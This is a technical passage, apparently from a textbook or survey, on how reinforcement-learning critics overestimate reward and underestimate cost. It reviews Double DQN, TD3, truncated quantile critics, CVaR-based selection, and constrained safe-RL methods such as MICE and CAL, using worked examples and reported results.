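Tables are impractical when the state is a screen of pixels. The Deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network and computes its targets from a second network, a copy that it refreshes periodically. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, makes one change, which is that the current network selects the next action and the older copy estimates its value.

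"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN's estimates with the rewards its policies collected, and reports overestimation in all 49 Atari games tested. These games were deterministic, so the errors came from learning itself. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates grew enormously, and scores dropped as the growth began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the rewards its policies collected. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score was 114.7%, against 93.5% for DQN. When games began from positions that a human expert had reached, the medians were 88.4% for Double DQN and 47.5% for DQN.

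The gain was far from universal. Scores rose from 233% to 617% on *Road Runner* but fell from 63% to 21% on *Centipede*, and DQN already played *Pong* optimally despite overestimating. The study measured bias and score, but the scores are weak evidence about how agents handle hazards, because an agent that loses a life in an Atari game loses points and then plays another game.

Double DQN only partly separates selecting an action from valuing it, because the older copy of the network shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in all of 57 games except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their method, which is closer to the original Double Q-learning, trains two Q-functions, each on its own samples. Each Q-function uses the other to value the actions it selects, though the two share most of their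 network. The method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored better in 47, and its aggregate score was 31% higher.

Further separation kept reducing the overestimates but stopped helping the scores. Two fully separate networks often underestimated, and their advantage over Double DQN fell to 23%. When the separate networks also drew on separate stores of experience, the estimates fell further and performance was poor. In one variant that updated twice as often, underestimates in *Battle Zone* grew uncontrollably. Nagarajan and colleagues say their results do not show that reducing overestimation caused the better scores. When they doubled their method's update rate, it still overestimated less than Double DQN, which ruled out fewer updates as the sole reason for its lower overestimation.

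### The lower of two critics

A robot that can set its joints to any angle has infinitely many actions, so it cannot list them and pick the one with the highest estimated value. Instead, it trains an actor to produce actions that the critic rates highly, which approximates taking the maximum. If the critic overrates an unusual movement, training pushes the actor towards it.

In 2018 Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proposed the usual correction as part of an algorithm called TD3. It trains two critics and bootstraps from the lower one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the target as

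y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so taking the lower of the two critics' estimates is a pessimistic correction that grows with their disagreement. If both critics are unbiased with independent, normally distributed errors, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average for any fixed action. Taking the minimum does not correct a mistake that both critics make equally. This can happen because they train on the same batches of experience towards the same target, and both may lack data from beyond the ledge.

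The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that underestimating values is usually less dangerous than overestimating them, because underestimates may only slow improvement, while overestimates can drive the actor towards high values that do not exist. Near a hazard, this is reasonable if the hazardous actions are the ones the critics disagree about. But if the agent has seldom tried stopping, taking the minimum of the critics' estimates will also lower the estimated value of stopping.

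How far the minimum goes depends on the numbers of critics and actions. Maxmin Q-learning, from Lan and colleagues, keeps N estimates of every Q-value, takes the lowest for each action, and then takes the maximum over actions. Under Thrun and Schwartz's assumptions, with all m actions equally good, the average bias of the target is

γε (1 − 2t), where t is the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1 to m

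For ten actions, with ε at 1 and γ at 0.95 as before, this gives:

| Estimates per action, N | Average bias of the target |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.78 |
| 2 | +0.44 |
| 3 | +0.18 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.38 |

Two estimates therefore remove less than half of the bias here, and four remove all of it. With only two actions, two estimates produce a slight underestimate. The noise in each estimate is held fixed in the table. Dividing a fixed amount of data among more estimates would make each estimate noisier and the biases larger, but would not change the signs of the biases.

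Lan and colleagues tested Maxmin Q-learning on two versions of the earlier task with a safe exit and eight noisy actions. Overestimation helped in one version and hurt in the other, so no single number of estimates, N, is best. For every N they tried between 2 and 8, the agent progressed towards the best policy in both versions. When the noisy region was worth less than the exit, the agent learned faster with more estimates. This is one of the few experiments to measure which way the agent goes, by comparing its probability of entering the noisy region with the best policy's.

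Maxmin Q-learning was also more robust when Lan and colleagues added noise to the rewards in *Mountain Car*, a standard task in which a car has to reach a hilltop in as few steps as possible. At the highest noise level, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. These results measure reward, in the form of steps taken.

### Normalizing the critic instead

Another approach is to constrain the critic's network so that it makes smaller errors, rather than using pessimism to correct the target afterward. Layer normalization and spectral normalization both do this, although neither was designed for maximization bias. Layer normalization rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard average and spread, which limits how large the output can get for an unfamiliar action. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can magnify differences between inputs.

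Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, testing more than 60 combinations of techniques on 14 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. They measured bias as the critic's estimate minus the return from actual rollouts. Layer and spectral normalization reduced this bias more than methods designed to reduce it, such as taking the minimum of two critics. The effect on reward depended on the task. Taking the minimum helped in locomotion but considerably worsened performance in manipulation, such as hammering or pushing an object. Layer normalization was essential for making a simulated dog run but did very poorly on the manipulation tasks, where spectral normalization worked better.

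In both sets of tasks, overestimation correlated more strongly with low reward than any other measurement did. But it was not the best predictor for the dog, where overestimation was highest. Unstable training can cause both bad estimates and bad policies, so the correlation does not measure how much the bias itself reduced reward.

If normalization already controls the errors, also taking the minimum of the critics may only add needless pessimism. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) replaced the minimum with the average in a heavily regularized network, and reward improved significantly without any increase in overestimation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) also found that averaging worked better when training a simulated humanoid robot to walk over rough terrain with layer normalization. That comparison used the reward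 for moving at the commanded speed, and a higher reward does not necessarily mean fewer falls.

Other recent work still depends on the minimum. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports that it was crucial for stable training with critics that predict a whole range of returns. *ADDQ* (2025), which also uses such critics, found that selecting an action with one critic and valuing it with another was not enough for continuous control, and that its own adaptive method could not match the minimum. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports that removing the corrections for overestimation substantially reduced performance. These results also concern reward and stability. They make it unwise to drop the minimum from an arbitrary design, but they don't contradict the case for averaging, which applies to networks with strong regularization.

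Batch normalization can introduce bias because it rescales signals using the statistics of a batch of data, which may not fit the actions a changing actor now proposes. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that leaving it in training mode while the critic evaluated the actor's new actions greatly increased the average bias and its variability, compared with two other configurations.

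Even when layer normalization keeps the estimates under control, the policy may perform worse. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker with very wide critics and four updates per step, using the same 32 random seeds with and without layer normalization. An automatic guard stopped any run whose critic's loss or values exploded. It stopped 17 of the 32 runs without normalization and none of the runs with it. But in the 15 pairs where both runs finished, the median return was 84.8 with normalization and 251.7 without it.

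Bu and colleagues tracked the size of the value estimates, not their error, so the experiment shows that normalization prevented runaway growth but doesn't show how much bias it removed. Across 64 ordinary runs, how fast the values grew early in training had almost no correlation with how well the agent learned to walk, as measured by the run's best return. The explosions seem to happen at larger scales. The guard stopped none of 24 runs that used smaller networks and standard-size batches, even at sixteen updates per step, though those runs were only half as long.

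## Critics that predict a range of outcomes

The return is the total discounted reward that follows a choice. Most of the critics discussed so far predict only the average return, while a distributional critic predicts the range of possible returns. Some designers cut off the top of that range to counter overestimation, others favor actions whose range extends higher to encourage exploration, and others rank actions by their worst returns. All three methods depend on how much returns vary, which is different from how wrong the critic is.

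### Quantiles in place of an average

Many distributional critics predict quantiles. The 10% quantile is the level that the return falls below 10% of the time. Suppose the delivery robot's critic has learned five quantiles for each of two routes:

| Route | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Ramp | −15 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 5 |

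An ordinary critic would value both routes at 5. The quantiles show that the ramp usually gives a higher return but sometimes a very low one. Most distributional agents still choose the action with the highest average return, though, so learning the range of outcomes does not by itself make an agent avoid risk.

To learn these numbers, the agent bootstraps from every quantile. It multiplies each quantile of the next state by the discount factor and adds the reward, which gives a set of targets. Each prediction then moves to reduce a lopsided penalty. If u is the target minus the prediction and τ is the quantile's level, the penalty is

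τu when u is positive, and (1 − τ)|u| when u is negative

For the 90% quantile, the loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction converges to the value that 90% of targets fall below.

The gap between −15 and 12 reflects randomness in the outcomes, so it doesn't show how accurate either number is. Every quantile is an estimate, and the lowest ones are hard to learn because few of the agent's experiences provide information about them.

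A critic with too few quantiles can fail to represent a rare, large loss even with unlimited data. The earlier option pays 1 on 99% of tries and loses 1,000 on the rest. If a critic has 25 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at the 2% level, where the return is still 1. Even a perfectly trained critic would predict 1 for all 25 and value the option at 1, when its true average is −9.01. With 200 quantiles, the lowest two fall within the worst 1%, and the predicted average is correct.

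### Dropping the highest quantiles

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, used quantiles to correct overestimation. Their algorithm, Truncated Quantile Critics or TQC, builds its training target as follows:

1. Several critics each predict a list of quantiles for the next state and the action the actor would take there.
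2. The algorithm pools all the lists into one.
3. It sorts the pooled values from lowest to highest.
4. It drops a fixed number of the highest values.
5. It discounts the rest, adds the reward, and trains every critic on the result.

(The full algorithm also includes a term that rewards the actor for varying its actions.)

Suppose one critic predicts the ramp's quantiles as in the table, and a second predicts −10, 6, 9, 14 and 21. Their averages are 5 and 8, and the pooled average is 6.5. Dropping the two highest values, 14 and 21, lowers it to 3.75. Both came from the second critic, because pooling the values before dropping any removes more from whichever critic predicts higher ones. In the experiments with five critics, about 35% of the values dropped in a given situation came from the critic with the most dropped. Over all situations, the critics had nearly equal shares dropped, so different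 critics were overestimating in different situations.

Kuznetsov and colleagues measured bias on a task with a single state, where they could compute the true values. The agent chose a number between −1 and 1, and the reward was a wavy function of that number, with noise added. They compared TQC with averaging several critics and with taking their minimum, varying the strength of each correction. TQC achieved the smallest bias and the least variation in its errors.

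On five simulated walking and running tasks, Kuznetsov and colleagues compared returns with TD3 and with SAC, another actor-critic algorithm that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The returns below are in thousands, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | TD3 | SAC | TQC | Quantiles dropped per critic, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.31 | 2.86 | 3.71 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 15.12 | 12.41 | 18.09 | 0 |
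| Walker | 5.11 | 5.76 | 7.03 | 2 |
| Ant | 5.68 | 6.16 | 8.01 | 2 |
| Humanoid | 5.40 | 7.76 | 9.54 | 2 |

TQC had the highest return on every task, but truncation explains only part of the gain. The best setting on HalfCheetah used no truncation, so the improvement there must come from other changes, such as quantile critics and more and larger networks. The Humanoid reward includes 5 points for every step before the robot falls, so the return there partly reflects staying upright. None of the figures shows falls separately.

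Truncation also penalizes randomness in outcomes, even when the critics make no errors. If two critics both predict the table's quantiles exactly, dropping the two highest of the ten pooled values lowers the corridor's estimated value from 5 to 4.5 and the ramp's from 5 to 3.25. The actor compares actions using all the quantiles, so this reduction affects its choices one step earlier, when it decides whether to head towards the ramp. TQC would therefore make the robot somewhat risk-averse, which helps in this case. But it would do nothing about the hidden one-in-100 disaster, because all the quantiles there are 1 and dropping the highest leaves their average unchanged.

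### How much to drop

In *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) tried dropping 0, 2 or 5 quantiles per critic on six tasks, and no setting did well on all six. Dropping none was much worse on three tasks and unstable on a fourth. Dropping 2 was the best compromise but clearly fell behind on two.

Their alternative adjusts the number of dropped quantiles during training. Roughly every thousand steps, the algorithm compares the critics' recent estimates with the returns the agent received. It drops more quantiles if the estimates were too high and fewer if they were too low. This matched the best fixed setting on each task and lowered the average error in the value estimates. The number of quantiles it dropped differed widely between tasks and changed during training.

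In *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*, Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea on three algorithms. With TQC, one adaptive run performed about as well as the second-best setting from a full search. The second algorithm blends the minimum and the average of two critics. On the Walker task, automatic tuning brought its bias closer to zero than several fixed settings did, but those settings earned considerably more reward. The same thing happened with the third, Maxmin Q-learning, on a helicopter game. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that a single correction for all states may be too inflexible. An average bias of zero could combine underestimates on safe ground with overestimates near a ledge, and tuning on the average would leave both in place.

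### Acting on the optimistic end

If the robot ranks the two routes by the average of their top two quantiles, the corridor scores 6.5 and the ramp 11.5. If it instead adds half a standard deviation to each route's overall average, the scores are about 5.7 and 10. Both rules make the robot prefer the ramp, although the routes are equally good on average. The first rule would favor the ramp even if all the ramp's quantiles were 4 lower, which would reduce its overall average to only 1.

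In *Pitfall of Optimism*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) studied how this preference affects learning. They tested the shrinking bonus from "Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration", which counts only the spread above the median, so a loss such as the ramp's −15 doesn't affect it. In their test, the agent starts in the middle of a row of five positions. The left end gives a reward of about 10, and the right end gives about 5 or 13 with equal probability. The right end averages 9, so the best policy is to go left.

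The agent with the bonus kept going right. It learned the right end's returns accurately but had too little experience of the left end to estimate its value. By the time it began to try other actions, the bonus had shrunk so much that the agent mostly followed its existing estimates, which were still based on the uneven data the bonus had led it to collect.

Cho and colleagues then varied the spread at the right end while keeping its average at 9. The table shows how many times each agent took the best action.

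| Rewards at the right end | No bonus, occasional random actions | Shrinking bonus | Bonus with random sign and size | Random weights on quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 12,293 | 9,997 | 14,344 | 14,546 |
| 5 or 13 | 12,108 | 9,251 | 15,507 | 15,142 |
| 1 or 17 | 11,619 | 7,257 | 13,404 | 14,354 |

The agent with the shrinking bonus did worse as the spread grew, while the others changed much less. The average reward never changed, so the decline comes from the randomness of the outcomes.

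The last column shows the remedy that Cho and colleagues propose, perturbed quantile regression. Before each action, the agent draws random weights for the quantiles, then picks the action with the highest weighted average. One draw may emphasize good outcomes and the next bad ones. The weights affect only the choice of action, and the training targets keep the original quantiles. The perturbation shrinks over time, fast enough that Cho and colleagues can prove the average values converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy.

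On 55 Atari games, this method's median score was 124% of a human tester's, compared with 118% for QR-DQN, the quantile-based algorithm it modifies. Two stronger algorithms, IQN and Rainbow, reached 131% and 154%. When the games randomly repeated the agent's previous action, the method's median was 123%, about the same as IQN's and Rainbow's and above QR-DQN's 93%. So the method improves exploration, but randomizing the criterion does not make the agent cautious. If a safe option and a gamble have the same average, but the gamble has a one-in-100 chance of disaster, nearly all of the gamble's quantiles are higher. By a rough calculation with the method's default settings, it would choose the gamble in about four out of five draws of the criterion.

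### Choosing by the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z ≤ q_α ]

Here Z is the random return and q_α is its quantile at level α. With five quantiles and α at 0.4, CVaR is the average of the lowest two, which is 3.5 for the corridor and −3.5 for the ramp. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the ordinary average.

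Emphasizing bad outcomes can make agents safer. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, 2022) gave extra weight to cases where the agent performed poorly. In six Safety Gym environments, which record a separate cost for unsafe events, moderately pessimistic weightings lowered the cost and raised the reward. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) found that a fixed level of caution was not the best choice. Its agent adjusts its caution at every step according to how unfamiliar the situation appears, which reduced failure rates by up to a factor of seven in simulated locomotion. Unfamiliarity is a sign of estimation uncertainty, which CVaR, the average return over the worst outcomes, does not measure by itself.

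Using CVaR does not correct overestimation. If the critic overestimates every quantile by the same amount, it overestimates CVaR by that amount too. For example, if crossing a ramp always gives −1 but the critic predicts 3 at every quantile, the estimated CVaR is 3 and the robot crosses. Choosing the action with the highest estimated CVaR is also subject to the optimizer's curse. For normally distributed returns, an estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 1.9 times as noisy as an estimate of the average from the same data, so choosing the highest of several estimates inflates the result about 1.9 times as much. The true CVaR in that case is 1.75 standard deviations below the average, which is often more than enough to offset the error. But this margin shrinks as outcomes become less random, so it offers the least protection when an action's outcome is certain and its estimate is wrong.

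Applying CVaR one step at a time can also make a robot more cautious than the CVaR of the whole episode requires. Suppose the robot starts badly in 40% of episodes, and those episodes end up as the worst 40% whatever it does next. The CVaR of the whole episode at α = 0.4 is the average over the bad starts, so the best plan after a bad start is risk-neutral. A robot that recomputes CVaR from its current position would be cautious there instead. Lim and Malik showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that the standard way of selecting actions can fail to optimize either the CVaR of whole episodes or the CVaR reapplied at each step. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that existing methods are biased in how they optimize their risk measures. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues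 later developed one solution, which adds a running record of past rewards to the agent's state.

### Checking the predicted risks

Even a correct rule for using the quantiles works only if the quantiles are accurate. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) compared predicted ranges of outcomes with real ones in three simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for states where the critic's top two actions appeared to trade off risk, with neither better at every quantile, then restarted the game from each of those states and played on 2,000 times per action.

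Among the 2% of states where the critics predicted the largest trade-offs, the audit confirmed none of the predictions and refuted between 40% and 95% of them, depending on the algorithm and game. Some of the refuted predictions came from *Breakout* after the player had irretrievably lost the ball. All 2,000 continuations gave the same return, but the critic predicted a wide range of returns for both actions. Prasad attributes the concentration of errors among these states to a form of the winner's curse, because ranking states by predicted risk favors the largest errors.

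These games may contain few real trade-offs, so Prasad also built a corridor in which the agent could take a sure 0.5 or a gamble with the same average. Here the audit confirmed 97% of the predictions, and choosing by CVaR gave the safer action at least 99% of the time. Quantile critics can therefore learn risk when it is real and visible in the agent's observations. The results in the games were much less reliable. The next table shows how often each rule led to the safer action in heavily flagged states where the actions truly differed in CVaR at α = 0.1. C51 is a distributional algorithm that learns probabilities for fixed return levels.

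| Game | QR-DQN, by CVaR | QR-DQN, by average | C51, by CVaR | C51, by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 81% | 44% | 65% | 71% |
| *Seaquest* | 34% | 63% | 28% | 56% |
| *Asterix* | 52% | 48% | 36% | 57% |

Each percentage rests on only 14 to 35 states, so the smaller differences mean little. But in *Seaquest*, both algorithms chose the riskier action most of the time when they selected actions by CVaR, and Prasad found no way to tell in advance in which games this would happen. Training the agent to maximize CVaR did not help, since the audit still refuted 88% to 98% of its strongest predictions. Averaging five critics lowered the share of strongest predictions that the audit refuted in each of the three games, but only from 100% to 98% in *Seaquest*, and the audit still refuted more than half of them in every game.

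### Pessimistic critics as risk-averse agents

By taking the lower of two critics, TD3 in effect subtracts half the gap between them, which is also the standard deviation of their estimates. From this, Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, argue that algorithms such as TD3 and SAC are approximately risk-averse in the economist's sense. They use an exponential utility, for which the sure amount that is as good as an uncertain value V is

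(1/2β) log E[ exp(2βV) ] ≈ average of V + β × variance of V

The average is over the critics, and a negative β means risk aversion. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used the same score, apart from a factor of 2, for an agent unsure about its environment.

The approximation is good only when the critics nearly agree. With β at −1 and estimates of 4 and 6, the minimum and the approximation are both 4, and the exact formula gives 4.34. With estimates of 0 and 10, the minimum is 0, the approximation gives −20, and the exact formula gives 0.35. For this β and two critics, the exact formula is never further than 0.35 from the minimum. The argument is therefore stronger than its derivation suggests, at least when rewards are large enough that a difference of 0.35 doesn't matter.

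However, this is an aversion to disagreement between critics, which Nauman and Cygan distinguish from CVaR's aversion to spread in outcomes. If two critics agree on the table's quantiles, the minimum of their averages is 5 for both routes, while CVaR favors the corridor. As more data brings the critics into agreement, taking the minimum stops penalizing the ramp, but CVaR and TQC still penalize it. TQC therefore behaves more like a risk-averse agent than TD3 does.

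The penalty also has to exceed the maximization bias before an agent becomes cautious overall. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, taking the lower of two estimates still left the target 0.44 too high, so a pessimistic formula can still produce optimistic estimates.

Nauman and Cygan's algorithm trains two actors. A pessimistic one supplies the training targets, and an optimistic one explores by seeking actions on which the critics disagree. When the optimistic actor did both jobs, performance across 15 tasks fell to 8% of the full algorithm's with two updates per step, and to 17% with sixteen. Separating the jobs keeps the optimism out of the value estimates. But the optimistic actor still chooses every action during training, so the separation would not protect a robot learning beside a real ledge.

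## Why learned danger estimates come out too low

A robot learning beside a real ledge could use constrained reinforcement learning, which estimates the danger of each action separately from its reward. The environment sends the agent a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for every collision, and a cost critic predicts the total discounted cost that will follow an action. The agent tries to maximize reward while keeping the predicted cost at or below a limit. But a cost critic makes errors like any other critic, and an agent that looks for actions with low predicted costs tends to choose ones whose costs the critic has underestimated.

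### Putting a price on harm

Many methods turn the limit into a price. If Q_R is the predicted reward, Q_C the predicted cost and d the limit, the agent looks for the policy that maximizes

Q_R − λ(Q_C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost, and it cannot be negative. Training alternates between improving the policy using the current λ and updating λ, which is raised if the predicted cost is above d and lowered if it is below d.

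An error in Q_C therefore distorts the penalty weight λ as well as the choice of action. Suppose the limit is 25 and the policy's true cost is 27. A critic that is 3 too low predicts 24, so the agent lowers λ when it should raise it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that very inaccurate reward estimates can still be useful if they rank the actions correctly, whereas the agent has to compare its cost estimate with a fixed limit. An underestimate shared by every action doesn't change their ranking, but it can still make the agent act when it should stop.

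### The lowest of several noisy costs

Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates mirrors picking the highest. If each estimate Q̂_C is right on average, then

E[ min Q̂_C(s, a) ] ≤ min Q_C(s, a)

Suppose a delivery robot must keep its danger score at or below 25, and it has three ways to cross a ramp, each with a true score of 27. It estimates the scores as 31, 28 and 22, which average 27. The robot takes the third way because the estimate is 3 under the limit, although the true score is 2 over. It could have used a corridor with a score of 5, but crossing the ramp earns more reward and both routes appeared to be allowed.

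If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, at least one of the three estimates would fall below 25 about 67% of the time. Bootstrapping then spreads the low estimate to the states that lead to the ramp.

A constrained agent, however, usually weighs cost against reward, so the size of the bias depends on λ, the weight on cost. For example, an agent might choose among ten equally good actions whose reward and cost estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. It picks the action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C. The error in that action's cost estimate averages −1.54λ/√(1 + λ²), where 1.54 is the average of the highest of ten standard normal errors.

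| Price of cost, λ | Average error in the selected action's cost estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 1 | −1.09 |
| Very large | −1.54 |

The more weight λ an agent gives to cost, the more it underestimates the cost of the actions it selects. At λ = 0, cost doesn't affect the choice, so there is no bias.

A trained critic can overestimate or underestimate cost, depending on λ. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found this in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, where they held λ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 while training a simulated one-legged hopper with a speed limit. They compared taking the minimum, maximum and average of two cost critics, and concluded that no single correction would suit the whole of training, because λ keeps changing. The calculation above cannot produce overestimates, but they could arise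 if errors in the reward and cost estimates tend to rise together. An agent seeking reward would then select actions whose cost it had overestimated.

### A memory of unsafe states

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias in two standard methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits how far the policy can move in one update. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ based on how large the excess cost is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is growing. Gao and colleagues compared each critic's predictions with the true cost, computed as the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost across the environments tested.

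These critics learn the cost of the current policy's actions, not of the action with the lowest estimate, so the inequality above does not apply to them directly. Gao and colleagues use an argument like Smith and Winkler's. Updating the policy with the critic's estimates produces a policy whose estimated cost is no higher than that of the policy accurate estimates would have produced, and whose true cost is no lower. So if the critic does not overestimate the cost of the policy based on accurate estimates, it cannot overestimate the cost of the policy based on its own, and it will usually underestimate it.

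Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation or MICE, stores the unsafe states that the agent visited under its previous policy. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an extra cost

c_M = √( Σ ξ/(ℓᵢ² + ξ) )

where ℓᵢ is the distance to stored state i and ξ is 0.001. A stored state identical to the current one adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of 0.03 adds about half, and one at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09. The penalty is therefore very local. MICE normalizes it and adds it to the cost critic's target:

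target = c + w c_M + γQ_C(s′, a′)

Here c is the ordinary cost and w is a weight. The weight rises when the critic has been underestimating cost, as judged from sampled episodes, and falls when it has been overestimating. It also shrinks towards zero over training, which the proof that the estimates converge to the right values requires. (The memory has a weakness of its own, since a safer policy supplies fewer unsafe states to store.)

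Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using 10 million steps and six random seeds per method. The limit on accumulated cost was 25, so an agent could do some unsafe things without violating it. On the navigation tasks, MICE violated the cost limit much less than the baselines did, with similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, it stayed under the cost limit throughout training. Two methods designed for zero violations were about as safe on the running tasks but earned less reward. PID Lagrangian earned more reward than MICE on one task, a simulated cheetah, but only while exceeding the cost limit.

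MICE also brought the error in predicted cost close to zero. Taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates, the reverse of TD3's correction, reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. MICE also kept to the limit better than this method did. Using more stored neighbors made the policy safer but took more computation. Compressing the states before comparing them saved time without increasing violations.

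### Does the bias cause the violations?

Gao and colleagues argue that underestimation leads directly to unsafe actions. The measurements on CPO and PID Lagrangian show only that the two occur together, and something else could cause both. For example, as an agent learns to get more reward, its policy may become riskier faster than its critic can update. The critic would then underestimate cost because its predictions still reflected an earlier, safer policy.

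The results with MICE are stronger evidence because they come from an intervention. But MICE changes two things at once, since it raises estimates that were too low and penalizes the agent for going near places where it was unsafe before. The paper's own worst-case bound makes this clear:

true cost of the new policy ≤ d − I + an allowance for the size of the update

I is the new policy's expected total extra cost from the memory. In this bound, the extra cost has the same effect as lowering the limit. An agent with a perfect critic would presumably also violate a limit of 25 less often if its designers gave it a limit of 20.

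In an ablation that addresses this objection, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory's cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced reward, and the agent violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3. If MICE worked only by making the agent more cautious, the larger constant should have led to fewer violations. But a constant penalizes every state equally, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid any particular one. The ablation shows that it matters where the penalty falls, but it leaves open whether MICE helps by correcting the estimates or by placing a useful penalty around known hazards.

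An experimenter could separate these explanations by lowering the limit by I and leaving the biased critic unchanged. If violations fell as much as they do with MICE, the bias would have mattered little. The mechanism is sound, and the existing results make it plausible that underestimation contributes to violations, but they don't show how much.

### Conservative critics and lost reward

Wu and colleagues found the same problem in SAC-Lag, which adds a cost limit to the SAC algorithm and learns from stored past experience. Compared with the average cost of 100 test episodes, its critic severely underestimated cost, and the agent often broke the limit. Their correction trains several cost critics and uses

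predicted cost = average of the critics + k × their standard deviation

If three critics predict 20, 22 and 30, their average is 24, which is under a limit of 25. The standard deviation is 4.3, so adding 0.5 standard deviations (k = 0.5) raises the prediction to 26.2, which is over the limit.

Wu and colleagues then varied k, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a dose-response test. Larger values generally lowered the cost in both training and testing, but very large ones also reduced reward. With k at 0 there were many more violations, and on two navigation tasks the agent never learned to stay within the limit. These results support a causal role for underestimation, but the same ambiguity remains, because raising k also gives the agent a safety margin that an accurate critic would not.

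To recover the lost reward, the full algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian or CAL, adds local policy convexification. In the policy update it replaces λ with

max{ 0, λ + κ(Q_C − d) }

where Q_C is now the conservative prediction and κ is a positive constant. With λ at 2, κ at 0.5 and a limit of 25, a prediction of 27 raises the price to 3 immediately, and a prediction of 23 lowers it to 1. The policy then swings less around the limit, so the agent collects more experience of similar behavior. The critics come to agree, the safety margin shrinks, and the agent can move closer to the true limit. On two example tasks, CAL with k at 0.5 had far fewer violations during training than the conservative critics had alone with a much larger k. Without the added term, the policy oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and safety.

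On one navigation task where costs were rare, CAL's conservative prediction did not exceed the true cost early in training. Like TD3's correction, it does little to fix an error that all the critics share.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where the policy bids for advertisers and could change only once a week. A violation meant missing an advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL had a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them. One of those methods, which limits the conditional value at risk of the cost, had brought in nothing the week before and still had a violation rate of 22.6%. So a more cautious criterion can lose reward without preventing violations.

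Zhang and colleagues adjust the correction during training instead of choosing its direction in advance. Their method trains N cost critics, drops some of their predictions and averages the rest. It drops the lowest predictions if the critics have been underestimating cost, and the highest if they have been overestimating it. The SAC version kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks and earned more reward than five on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh experience. A version with truncated quantile critics went over the limit on four tasks, but by less than 1% on three of them.

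An ablation in the same study points to another source of violations. The limit applies to the cost of a whole episode, but earlier algorithms compared it with the average predicted cost over all stored states, including those near the end of an episode. Zhang and colleagues averaged over starting states only. Without this change, the agent was far too cautious on one task and greatly exceeded the limit on another. An unbiased critic would not have prevented these failures, because the algorithm was comparing the wrong quantity with the limit.

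### Exploring without ignoring cost

Overestimating cost can keep an agent from finding a safe solution. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) gave agents a cost limit and placed them in a maze with a short path and a long one. The short path usually cost little but carried a small chance of a cost far above the limit. The long path had a fixed cost within the limit. A risk-neutral agent took the short path, while a risk-averse one took neither and never reached the goal. According to McCarthy and colleagues, the risk-averse agent failed because it overestimated the cost of the long path, having explored it too little to learn that it was safe.

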